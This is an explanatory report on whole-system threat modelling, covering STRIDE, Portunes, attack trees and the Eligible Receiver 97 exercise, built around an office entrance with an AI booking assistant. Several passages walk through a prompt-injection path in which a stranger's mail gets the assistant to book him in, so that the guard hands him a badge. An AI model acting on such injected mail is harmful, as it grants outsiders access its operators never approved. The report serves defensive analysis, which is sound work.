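# Whole-system threat modelling of AI-enabled systems: physical, human and software attack paths

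## What a whole-system threat model is

Threat modelling means working out what to protect, from whom, how an attack could happen and what to do about it. The written result is a threat model. The best-known methods come from software development, and many threat models cover a single program. A whole-system threat model covers everything an attacker could use to reach a goal: the building and its hardware, the people and their procedures, and the software, including any AI model.

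### An office entrance

The ground floor of an ordinary office can serve as an example. A camera at a gate photographs each person who walks up, and a face-recognition model compares the picture with photographs of the staff. The gate opens if the model finds a match. A guard at a desk deals with anyone the gate doesn't open for and hands badges to visitors. An AI assistant reads the mail that staff and outsiders send to a reception address, books visitors' appointments and adds their names to the guard's list. The server room is upstairs, behind one more door.

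A stranger could try to get into that room by making the camera mistake him for an employee. He could also follow an employee through the gate while carrying a large box, or tell the guard that the gate has rejected him again and he is late for a meeting. He could send the assistant a message that gets it to book him in as a maintenance engineer, so that the guard finds his name on the list. An accomplice with access to the staff database could add his photograph, and the gate would then open for him without the model making a mistake. There may also be a loading bay at the back, and somebody who services the air conditioning probably already has a key.

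Suppose the company pays a laboratory to test the face-recognition model, and the laboratory finds that the model almost never mistakes a stranger for an employee, even when the stranger wears something designed to fool it. This result mostly closes the route through the camera, but it doesn't affect the routes through the box, the guard, the assistant, the database or the loading bay. The test also doesn't show what the gate does when the network is down, because whoever installed the gate decided that. The company has therefore learned little about whether a stranger can reach its servers.

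According to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), research on attacks against machine-learning models is limited partly because researchers attack stand-alone models, while in practice a model sits inside a larger system and a real adversary has to get through all of it. The paper concludes that attacks are harder in practice than in the laboratory. That seems right for attacks that go through the model, but every extra component also gives an attacker another possible way into the system without going through the model.

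### The vocabulary

The entrance is an AI-enabled system, meaning a working system that includes at least one AI model, together with its software, hardware, operators and setting. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written largely at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly describes chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. The guard and the server-room door are also part of the system, although neither is software.

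The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can act on the system. It has a physical part (gate, doors, camera, cables), a human part (the guard, staff who hold doors open, the procedure for a forgotten badge) and a software part (the assistant, the staff database, the face-recognition model). An attack path is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from a starting position to a goal, and it can cross from one part of the surface to another. For example, an attacker could email the assistant to get a name onto a list, collect a badge from the guard and walk upstairs. AMU Edge's *Cybersecurity Terms and Definitions*, a glossary adapted from US government sources, counts planning and preparation among the steps, which is sensible because defenders can sometimes notice an attack during preparation.

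A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram where privileges or the level of trust change. The gate is an obvious example, and the assistant's inbox is a less obvious one, because text from anyone can become an entry on a list that the guard trusts.

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary against an organisation or system so that its defenders can learn. According to NIST's *red team* entry, which reproduces the definition in a 2022 US government glossary, the team should demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. A penetration test, which is usually narrower, is an authorised attack on a defined target to find exploitable weaknesses. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) limits it to the security features of "an application, system, or network". A penetration test of the visitor-booking software could therefore leave the guard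 untested.

Social engineering is the use of deception or persuasion to get a person to give information or access, as in the story about the late meeting. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The booking assistant is vulnerable to it because the model receives both its instructions and the mail it reads as text. The assistant is also an agent, an AI model that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or moving a machine. A successful injection matters more here because the assistant can add a name to the guard's list.

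An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong output. Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Slipping a photograph into the staff database is similar to poisoning, but it doesn't affect the model's training. The model correctly compares two pictures, one of which should not be in the database.

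### Four steps

Research on adversarial examples has its own threat model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of adversarial examples in neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues. It describes the standard that grew out of that work, under which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. According to the paper, it is unclear how this standard applies to real deployments. The threat model is also narrow, because it assumes the attacker wants only a wrong label and it leaves out the physical site where the system runs.

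Software developers have a fuller procedure, which threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack introduced as four questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. The team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good job. According to Tufts University, many organisations have since adopted these questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners, and *Threat Modeling Project*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, both soften the last question to "a good enough job". That is probably a more realistic standard, since nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete.

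In practice the questions become four steps.

1. **Scope the system.** A University of Wisconsin course text has the team identify users, active components, data and trust boundaries. For the entrance, the list would hold staff, visitors and the guard, the gate and the assistant, the staff photographs and the visitor list. Much of the outcome depends on this step. If the team writes "face-recognition gate" at the top of the page, the loading bay will not turn up later.
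2. **Identify threats.** The team goes through the components and boundaries and writes down what could go wrong at each, in sentences specific enough to check. "The assistant is insecure" is useless. "A mail from outside can put a name on the visitor list although no employee expects a visitor" is a threat that somebody can test.
3. **Choose countermeasures.** The team can redesign the system, add a control or accept the risk. Here AI models bring a difficulty, because many of their known weaknesses have no repair. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. They recommend designs that do not depend on perfect security in the model. For the booking assistant that might mean a rule that the guard rings the host before he hands over a badge.
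4. **Check the result.** Did the countermeasures go in, do they work, and did the team miss anything? A red team is one way to find out, by trying the paths. The check also needs repeating when the system changes. An entrance that had a human receptionist last year and has an AI assistant now needs a new threat model, even if nobody touched the gate.

Shostack (2024) makes a more modest case for the questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, where he recommends them as a common language across a business. Facilities, personnel and IT need such a language to discuss an office entrance, because each may run part of it.

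### The attacker

A threat model also includes a profile of the attacker, because what can go wrong depends on who is attacking. The profile covers the attacker's goal, resources, knowledge, starting access and willingness to risk being caught.

An attacker's goal matters because it affects which parts of the system they need to reach. A thief who wants laptops doesn't need to enter the server room, and a saboteur who wants the servers off may only need to reach the power supply. An attacker's resources are money, time, skill, equipment and helpers. Their starting access can range from standing on the pavement outside to having a cleaner's key.

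Laboratory work on AI models tends to assume that the attacker knows more than a real one would. Many published attacks use the model's gradients, which are calculated from its inner workings and show how each small change to an input affects the output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for intruders, points out that a real attacker cannot see the gradients of a deployed model, and that nobody designs these products for outsiders to query. An attacker outside the office has much the same problem with the face-recognition model, unless the company bought a common product that he can also buy.

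An attacker's tolerance of being caught is easy to leave out of a threat model, but it changes the ranking of attack paths considerably. Someone at the gate gets perhaps two tries before the guard notices, while someone in another country can send the assistant a thousand differently worded emails at very little risk. An intelligence service that hopes to return next year will avoid a route that leaves a broken lock, but a burglar may not mind.

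Sinha and colleagues describe how established red teams in computer security fill in such profiles by modelling particular attackers or types of attacker, using intelligence about real ones. They also advise teams to revise the profiles frequently. One reason to use evidence is to avoid what the University at Albany's glossary calls mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's values, perceptions and ways of deciding. For example, an engineer who works on face recognition may well imagine an attacker who also works on it.

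### Eligible Receiver 97

The term "red team" goes back to the 1960s, when American analysts used red for the side that played the Soviet Union. By the 1970s the US government was sponsoring "tiger teams" to break into its shared computers. Eligible Receiver 97, a military exercise that the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran in June 1997, combined network intrusion, deception of staff and staged physical operations in one scenario.

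A team of 25 officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, played hackers working for hostile states, chiefly North Korea and Iran, that wanted relief from US sanctions. The team first simulated attacks on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities and the island of Oahu. Both the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* slides and the journalist Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, record that it then broke into the military's own networks for real. Lawyers limited the team to commercially available equipment and software, which in effect set part of the attacker profile. The profile also allowed a generous three and a half months to prepare.

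The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but by Kaplan's account the team needed four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password, and others had "password" or "12345". Two people searched rubbish bins for more passwords. The team had the most trouble with the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate. One member eventually telephoned the office, claimed to be from the Pentagon's IT department and said he had to reset all the passwords, and the person who answered gave him the existing password.

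The physical side of the exercise became public much later. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle 2018), published by the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group in Washington, draws on newly declassified documents. Participants playing North Korean special forces and Iranians hijacked a ship at sea, the MV National Pride. The same campaign included attacks on two satellite-tracking sites, in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages, and more than a dozen electronic attacks on civilian power systems. Briefing slides from the exercise, posted by the Archive, show analysts tracking 150 warning signs of information warfare, 25 of them active at that point. Ten of the active signs concerned attacks on computer networks and four concerned physical destruction. The network list also included a physical act, the theft of computers.

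It is unclear how closely the organisers tied the ship and the hostages to the network intrusions. According to the Archive's announcement, the physical assaults built on intelligence that the red team had gathered. Martelle's own, more careful analysis finds only that the documents suggest a connection, and much of the record is still secret. The phone call and the rubbish bins are firmer evidence of attacks that combined different surfaces, though the accounts of them come mainly from Kaplan.

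The defenders did badly, partly because no one was responsible for defence across organisations. The Joint Chiefs' slides list poor security habits among the causes and note that no structure existed to coordinate the department's defence. Kaplan knows of one person who responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who saw something odd and took the server offline on his own initiative. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, later asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was. According to the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* briefing, the NSA afterwards passed 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency responsible for defence information systems and sent specialists to the affected commands. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending its networks.

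Real intrusions had also occurred by then. In February 1998, somebody attacked defence computers in a pattern that looked like preparation for something larger, while the United States was preparing operations in the Gulf. The worst case in the Joint Chiefs' slides is a coordinated strategic attack. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California with moderately sophisticated tools and perhaps a tutor abroad, which showed that attackers with very modest capabilities could break into those networks.

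### The easiest route

Whole-system threat modelling assumes that an attacker takes the easiest route to the goal, regardless of which department owns it. Sinha and colleagues write that adversaries "follow the path of least resistance", whether it runs through the AI or the ordinary software, and their case for testing systems instead of models depends on this assumption. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) rely on it less directly in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, where they criticise current red teaming of AI for concentrating on flaws in the model and overlooking users and surroundings. Sinha and colleagues also report and reject an opposing view, that AI and ordinary software differ in kind and that each needs red teaming focused on its own problems. Part of their answer is that attackers do not observe the division, which again depends on the assumption being true.

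Eligible Receiver only partly supports the idea that attackers take the easiest way in. The telephone call was clearly the easiest way into the intelligence directorate, yet the team seems to have tried it after its technical attempts had gone badly. Skilled hackers try technical attacks first, so "easiest" has to mean easiest for a particular attacker, given that attacker's skills and information. A stranger who doesn't know about the loading bay will not use it.

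The 2026 paper on network monitoring cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had ever used gradients to get past an intrusion detector. This fits the premise that attackers prefer the easiest path, since gradients are hard to use. But the lack of evidence comes from only one area of security, and victims may not learn how an intruder prepared an input. Attackers can also target AI models without gradients. The same paper describes blind alterations, which require no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack on it. An assistant that reads mail from strangers may well be the easiest way into the whole system.

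If the premise holds, attackers in real break-ins should cross from one surface to another when that saves effort, and target the AI model mainly when that is the easiest step. If attackers instead stay on one surface however much effort it takes, a company would lose little by having three departments test the gate, the guard and the assistant separately.

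## Mapping places, people and data together

Threat modelling in software often begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows where a system's data comes from, what happens to it and where it goes. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes four elements. External entities, which the article calls interactors, are people, programs and servers outside the system. Processes are running programs. Data stores are files and databases, and data flows carry data between the other elements. Security engineers added trust boundaries to this older notation as dotted lines.

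On a diagram of the office entrance, a visitor is an external entity, the AI assistant is a process, the visitor list is a data store and the visitor's mail is a data flow. The mail crosses a trust boundary on its way to the assistant.

### STRIDE, element by element

Kohnfelder and Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft as a list of six types of threat, each of which violates a property the system should have.

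| Threat | Property it breaks | Example at the office entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes to the assistant in an employee's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody changes an entry on the visitor list |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee books a visitor and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider finds out who is visiting |
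| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of mail stops all bookings |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A visitor's mail triggers an action that only staff may request |

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a technique called STRIDE per element, in which the team goes through the diagram and asks only about the threats that tend to affect each kind of element. The team considers all six STRIDE threats for a process, three for data flows and data stores (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and two for external entities (spoofing and repudiation). Shostack adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, since attackers may try to delete the record of their actions.

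Hernan and colleagues analyse a system that collects sales files from a sales force's laptops. Applying the three questions to the flow from the laptops to the server, they find that somebody could alter or read the files in transit, and that the server could be unreachable on the last day of the quarter. A variant called STRIDE per interaction examines each interaction between elements instead of each element. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares it with the per-element version.

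The shortened lists save a lot of work. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, so asking all six questions about every element could mean 900 questions. Even so, *TRACE* (2026), a paper on threat modelling for distributed organisations, says STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses include an explosion in the number of threats and dependence on the quality of the diagram.

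Microsoft warns in its guidance page *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. This is probably true, but it doesn't help most teams much. Shostack found that being told to think like an attacker meant nothing to many engineers, who were also reluctant to admit it. He compares the advice to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

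### What the diagram leaves out

Shostack writes that Microsoft chose data-flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and because a great many software attacks involve data moving through a system. A stranger with a large box who follows an employee through the gate moves no data, so the diagram doesn't show his route. It also has no symbol for a door or a key, and no place to record that the guard trusts the visitor list. It doesn't show physical distance either, so two elements drawn side by side may be in different countries.

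The guard does appear as an external entity, so STRIDE per element covers two threats involving him: somebody could pose as him, or he could deny having handed out a badge. It doesn't cover the possibility that he would give a badge to a stranger with a good story. Shostack acknowledges that failing to model people leads to security problems such as phishing, and writes that how to help engineers model people well is an open question. Ivanova's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Socio-Technical Aspects of Organisational Security*, similarly criticises risk assessments that overlook attacks on people and abstract away the building.

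Sensors are also easy to overlook. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), 26 students looked for threats to a small companion robot, worn on the shoulders, that acts as a voice assistant and monitors health. One group used ordinary data-flow diagrams, while the other had two extra symbols, one for links to the physical world, such as a microphone or a motor, and one for communication interfaces, such as USB.

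In the group with ordinary diagrams, 58 per cent left out the voice assistant's microphone, and nobody drew the battery. The group with the extra symbols found about 50 relevant attack scenarios per person, compared with 27 in the other group. Part of the difference may come from the software, which offered the first of these groups a ready-made microphone and USB port. The study is also small, and its stated group sizes (12 with the new symbols, 14 without) match its percentages only if they are swapped. Still, people may plausibly forget things they have no symbol for. The extended diagram covers a device and its casing, but cannot show rooms or who trusts whom.

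Going through a system one element at a time can also miss threats. Hernan and colleagues concede that showing each component is safe does not prove the whole system is safe, because threats often appear only when systems are joined. Joining them tends to break assumptions that the designers of each part made. For example, the designer of the visitor list may have assumed that only a receptionist would write to it.

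### Portunes

An insider who knows an organisation's security policies may be able to defeat their purpose without violating any of them, by combining physical, digital and social means. *Portunes* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2009) aims to find such combinations automatically. Dimkov's thesis, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (2012), explains that these gaps arise when specialists in three separate fields turn an organisation's general policies into locks, access rights and habits of trust.

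A later paper by Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, also called *Portunes*, describes the full model. It justifies the modelling by citing a US study of insider attacks in banking and finance, in which 87 per cent of attacks required no technical knowledge and 26 per cent used physical means or another employee's account.

The model is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Each node belongs to one of three layers. The spatial layer holds places, such as rooms, halls and lifts. The object layer holds people and physical things, such as computers and keys. The digital layer holds data, including files and operating systems. An edge between two places means they are neighbours. Every other edge means one node contains another, as when a room contains a person, a person carries a key or a computer stores a file. A person who knows a password is also treated as containing it.

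Six invariants, rules that hold at every moment, keep the graph physically possible.

1. An object is directly inside one thing at a time.
2. Every object is ultimately in some place, perhaps inside other objects.
3. An object cannot contain a place, so nobody can put a room in a laptop.
4. Data cannot contain an object.
5. Places and data never connect directly, so a file in a room has to be on something in the room.
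6. Data cannot contain itself, even through a chain of other data.

Loops can therefore occur only among places, because a person can walk in a circle through a building but nothing can contain itself.

Three actions change the situation. *Login* moves one node into another, such as a person into a room, a memory stick into a computer or a file onto a disk. *Logout* does the reverse. *Eval* delegates a task to another node. Every action is labelled with its origin, the node whose privileges it uses.

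A node's layer limits what it can do. People and things can move only to adjacent locations, while data can move any distance. The model represents copying by letting data enter a new node without leaving the old one. People can delegate tasks to other people or things in the same place, to things they carry, and to data anywhere. Data can delegate tasks only to other data, and places cannot delegate tasks.

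Each node also has a policy specifying who may do what to it. The policy has the form (identity, location, credentials) ↦ permitted actions, where ⊥ means an entry doesn't matter and ∅ means no credentials are needed.

- (⊥, ⊥, {key}) ↦ {login} describes a door that opens for anyone with the key.
- (John, ⊥, ∅) ↦ {login} describes a biometric door that opens only for John.
- (⊥, office, ∅) ↦ {login} describes data that anyone in the office can reach, and nobody elsewhere.

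An organisation can combine these conditions, for example by requiring that a person be John and have the key. Policies on people represent trust. If an employee has the policy (insider, ⊥, ∅) ↦ {login}, she will accept any object the insider gives her, but he would need permission for *eval* to have her carry out tasks. The model includes only the employee's trust in the insider, not his trust in her.

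### The road apple

A road apple is an infected memory stick that an attacker hands to an employee or leaves where she will find it. Dimkov and colleagues use the handover version as their running example, in a model with ten nodes. The outside world adjoins a hall, which adjoins a secure room. A server in the secure room stores confidential data. The insider starts outside with the stick, which contains a malicious program, and the employee is in the hall. The insider's own server is also outside.

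Anyone may enter the hall, but only the employee may enter the secure room, and the server can only be accessed from inside that room. The employee trusts the insider enough to take office supplies from him, so he walks into the hall and gives her the stick. She uses her own access rights to enter the secure room and plugs it in. The program moves to the server and copies the data to the insider's machine.

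Every step complies with the policy of the node it affects. The company also has a general policy that the data should never leave the server, but no node has a rule enforcing it.

A model of one domain would contain only part of this path. A network map shows that the data is accessible only from inside the room, but not how the program got there. A floor plan shows that the insider never enters the secure room and that an authorised employee carries an object into it. A chart of who trusts whom shows that one colleague accepted a memory stick from another. How often people plug in such sticks has to be measured in experiments and given to the combined model as an input.

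Dimkov and colleagues also provide a logic for querying the graph. A red team can ask for every path that ends with the data on an outside server, or only for those in which the insider enters the secure room himself. It can also exclude paths that involve dealing with staff, since rules of engagement sometimes forbid this. One alternative path in the paper is much like the case of the stranger with the box at the office gate. The employee uses her own authority to let the insider into the room, where he takes the data directly.

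### Dependence, protection and repair

*A hybrid threat model for smart systems*, a later paper by Valenza, Karafili and colleagues, also models human, physical and digital components, but it tracks the condition of each component instead of its movements. A component can be vulnerable, compromised or malfunctioning. Relations record whether one component contains, controls, connects, depends on, checks or replicates another. Further relations record which component protects or monitors another against a particular threat, and which can spread that threat.

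A tool called TAMELESS applies fourteen rules to derive new facts from the ones the user enters. For instance, if A depends on B and B can malfunction, then A can malfunction. The tool then draws the resulting attack graph.

The hybrid model's main addition is sabotage through dependence, in which an attacker disables one thing by damaging another that it relies on. In one worked case, a web server stands in a room with a biometric lock, digital attacks on the server are assumed to fail, and the staff are assumed to be trustworthy. The room's air conditioning relies on a fan outside the building. An attacker who damages the fan stops the air conditioning, then the server, then the website. Portunes would probably miss this, because an attack in Portunes succeeds when somebody learns a secret, reaches a restricted place or obtains an object. Portunes also has no detection mechanisms, though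 Dimkov and colleagues mention them as a possible extension. The hybrid model can be used to derive that defenders could notice a compromise and restore the system from a copy.

The hybrid model, however, covers how an attacker moves between places in less detail. In another worked case, the attacker steals the password to a safe through phishing and clones an employee's door card. The analysis leaves out how he got into the building for simplicity, but doing the same for the office entrance would omit most of the problem.

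Valenza and colleagues evaluated the model only on worked examples of the web server, the safe and a wind farm. The wind-farm case reconstructs an attack in which other researchers broke a lock and connected a small computer to the network inside a turbine. The cases show that the notation can express such attacks, but not that it helps anyone find new ones, since the modellers knew the path beforehand. In the safe case, the paper also wrongly lists a camera in the room as a way to prevent the theft. By the model's own definitions, monitoring something doesn't protect it, so the camera would only make the theft detectable.

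The paper claims to be the first to combine all three aspects for smart systems. *Next Generation of Hybrid Threats*, a one-page paper by Valenza from 2022, says that no existing framework can represent threats that cross them. These claims seem wrong, or at least depend heavily on the word "smart", because Portunes combined the three aspects years earlier. The longer paper's survey of related work doesn't mention Portunes.

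### The office entrance in three layers

Portunes suits the entrance better because most routes to the server room involve somebody walking there. A first map might look like this.

| Layer | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Street, lobby, corridor behind the gate, stairs, server room, loading bay | The street neighbours the lobby and the loading bay. Both neighbour the corridor, which leads to the stairs and the server room |
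| Objects | Guard, employees, visitor, air-conditioning engineer, badges, keys, camera, gate computer, reception computer, servers | The guard is in the lobby and holds the badges. The engineer carries a key |
| Data | Face-recognition model, staff photographs, visitor list, incoming mail, AI assistant, files on the servers | The model and photographs are on the gate computer. The list, mail and assistant are on the reception computer |

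Portunes represents a door or gate as a policy on the place behind it, not as a separate node. The corridor's policies therefore admit recognised employees and anyone with a badge. If people usually leave the door from the loading bay open, the corridor needs another policy that admits anyone who comes from there. People may first notice this policy when they write it down.

Portunes treats a biometric door as a check on identity, but a face-recognition model only checks whether a face resembles a stored photograph. A map that labels the door "employees only" therefore omits both the stranger who fools the camera and the accomplice who adds a photograph to the database. An analyst can include the accomplice by treating a photograph on file as a credential that anyone with write access to the database can issue.

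The AI assistant fits less well into Portunes. Dimkov and colleagues did not consider such a case, so the analysis that follows is this report's own.

The first problem is where to put the assistant in Portunes. The assistant is data, and the company can run copies of it at every office. A message that works on one copy will probably work on the others, whereas a stranger who persuades one guard has persuaded only that guard. But data in Portunes cannot delegate a task to a person, and the guard hands over a badge because the assistant has put a name on his list. An analyst could move the assistant to the object layer, as if it were a receptionist. It could then direct the guard, but it would have to be in one place, nobody could copy it, and it could take requests only from people in the same room, so a stranger could not reach it by email from another country.

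Another problem is that Portunes runs a delegated task with the privileges of the node where the task originated. A stranger has no right to write to the visitor list, so the booking he requests would fail in the model, even though it can succeed in reality because the assistant writes to the list with its own access. The analyst can recover this path by giving the assistant a task of its own, much as the employee in the road-apple example enters the secure room on her own authority. However, the map then no longer records that the stranger's mail caused the booking.

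Portunes policies either allow an action or forbid it, regardless of its content. This is reasonable for a file server, but an assistant may refuse a request in one wording and carry it out in another, so a probability describes its response better. If each message has a probability p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per message, 300 messages give about a 95 per cent chance. Attempts on the same model are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why usually refusing is a weak policy for an assistant that strangers can message repeatedly.

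The guard doesn't follow fixed rules either, and Valenza and colleagues acknowledge that real protections may hold only with some probability. When looking for paths, it seems safest to assume that both the guard and the assistant will accept any request they can carry out. The analyst can estimate the probabilities afterwards. This makes the map pessimistic, but the analyst can't estimate the probability of a path the map leaves out.

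### How much to draw

A map that shows every chair and cable is too detailed to use, and one that is too coarse leaves out details that an attack depends on. Dimkov and colleagues faced the same problem in computation. A full search of the road-apple example, which has only ten nodes, went through 600 states and 2,796 transitions. They reduced this to 16 states and 15 transitions by assuming that an attacker never loses an ability once he has it. The tool therefore treats every move as a copy, so someone who walks from the hall to the secure room counts as being in both.

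With this shortcut, searching a model with N nodes takes at most about N² steps. The models that penetration testers built all had fewer than 50 nodes, and the tool searched them in under ten seconds. The testers later carried out some of the scenarios it produced, so those were at least realistic. Half of the teams in that series of tests used brainstorming instead, but the paper was published before the comparison was complete. The shortcut cannot represent a guard who takes a badge back at the end of a visit, and it may report a path that needs the same key in two places at once.

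Hernan and colleagues suggest merging similar elements that lie inside the same trust boundary. Forty employees with the same access can therefore be one node, but an employee who can also edit the staff photographs needs her own, because merging her with the rest would either omit her attack path or show everyone as having it. They also check that every data store has somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads it. Their first diagram of the sales system fails this check because nothing reads the database. They note that a designer might call the reader out of scope, but that it is in scope for security.

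Mistakes about trust boundaries are harder to notice, because people use the boundaries to decide where to look. In the sales system, the flow from the analysis program to the database lies entirely inside a boundary, so it gets less attention than the flow from the laptops. But the designers may not yet have decided where the database will run. Hernan and colleagues point out that if it runs on a remote machine, the flow probably faces much the same threats as the one from the laptops. Mistakes about boundaries are also common among beginners. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) reports on student projects from three semesters. In two of those semesters, most of the teams that scored two for their STRIDE work had submitted only an overview diagram, without all the boundaries and components.

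At the office entrance, the team needs a boundary between the assistant and the visitor list so that they ask whether a stranger can get his own name onto the list. If they make the easy mistake of drawing only a single boundary around everything the company owns, the assistant, the list and the guard all lie inside it, and an entry that the assistant adds to the list looks like internal traffic. The team would then check who can send mail to the reception address, find that anyone can, and accept this because the address is meant to receive such mail.

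## Finding and ranking attack paths

Even the small map of the office entrance contains more routes to the server room than most red teams have time to try, so the team needs a way to write the routes down and decide which deserve attention. A common tool is the attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and shows which are alternatives and which must be completed together.

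### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The root of the tree is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination in it. The leaves are the steps at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

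The analyst gives each leaf a value and works up the tree. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. In Schneier's example, this leaves two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for all of them.

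An analyst can also combine values, for example to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. For the safe, this is a bribe of 20,000 dollars. Schneier then supposes that the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise, so that bribing him would cost 80,000 dollars. The cheapest attack would then cost only 60,000 dollars, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him. Making one path more expensive therefore helps the defender only up to the price of the next cheapest path.

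Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. In his attack tree for reading someone's encrypted message, breaking the encryption is one branch among many, and recording the victim's keystrokes is much easier. Yet people worried about whether PGP's keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Schneier compares using a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. Testing the face-recognition model in a laboratory has the same weakness if nobody also assesses the guard.

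Attack trees can also be reused. Someone who adds a safe's tree to a larger one needs only the value at its root, and doesn't have to understand locks. At the office, the facilities department could supply the value for the doors, and the IT department could supply the value for the booking assistant.

### What a tree means

Schneier described attack trees informally. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), gave them an exact meaning. In their account, a tree is simply a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves that together reach the goal. For example, a tree about breaking into a building might reduce to three attacks:

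- steal the key, open the door
- force the lock, open the door
- pick the lock, open the door

Two trees that reduce to the same list describe the same attacks, even if their branches are arranged differently. Two rules are enough to flatten any tree into its list. One merges an AND node into the AND node above it, and the other splits an AND node that contains alternatives into one copy for each alternative. The list doesn't record the order of the steps. Mantel and Probst (2019) think this and later formal work have answered the complaint that attack trees are ambiguous.

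The exact meaning lets an analyst check a calculation, because working upwards through the tree should give the same answer as working through the flat list of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk show that it does if neither combining rule depends on the order or grouping of its terms, and if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Costs satisfy the last condition because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). Schneier mentions probability of success as a possible value without saying how to combine it. For the most likely single path, the OR rule is the maximum and, if the steps are independent, the AND rule is the product. The product also distributes over the maximum, since x × max(y, z) = max(x × y, x × z).

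| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Minimum | Sum |
| How likely is the best single path to succeed? | Maximum | Product |
| How much damage could an attack do? | Maximum | Sum |
| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | Minimum | Maximum |
| Is any attack possible? | Yes if any child is | Yes if all children are |

The table follows Mauw and Oostdijk except for the probability rule, though their formula for the last row seems to have the two operations reversed.

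Some sensible questions don't fit these conditions. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of the cost of defending against every attack. The defender can stop an attack by blocking its cheapest step, so it seems natural to take the minimum at an AND node and the sum at an OR node. Suppose two routes both pass the guard and then divide, and it costs 3 to fix the guard and 4 to fix each later step. The formula gives 3 on a tree where the guard appears once, but 6 on the flat list, because there it counts the cost of fixing the guard twice.

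A similar problem arises in calculating the chance that at least one of several routes works, because routes can share steps. If two routes begin with the same step, which succeeds half the time, and every later step is certain to succeed, the attacker's overall chance is 0.5. Treating the routes as independent gives 0.75.

An analyst can also use the tree to discard attacks that don't suit a particular attacker. If the attacker has 100,000 to spend, the analyst can remove any branch that already costs more, since further steps will not make it cheaper. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that such pruning is safe for conditions of this kind, but not for every condition. For example, an analyst looking for attacks that don't cost exactly 10 might delete an intermediate node that costs 10, even though it is part of an attack that costs 15 in total.

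### Attack graphs and attack-defence trees

People usually build an attack tree by working backwards from the attacker's goal. Software generates an attack graph by starting with a description of the system and working out where the attacker can get to from his starting position. Each node is typically a situation, and each edge is a step that changes it. The search in Portunes works this way, and TAMELESS derives its graphs from facts about components. Mauw and Oostdijk cite Phillips and Swiler's 1998 network research as an early example of attack graphs. They describe attack graphs as a separate field that studies sequences of events and whose papers did not refer to work on attack trees.

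Unlike a tree, a graph can keep the order of steps, so it can represent a badge that the guard hands out and later takes back. Software that generates graphs also works through combinations that a tired analyst would skip. However, it can use only what is in the system description, and graphs grow quickly, as the road-apple example showed. It probably makes sense to generate graphs for computer networks, where software can collect much of the description, and to draw trees by hand for the rest.

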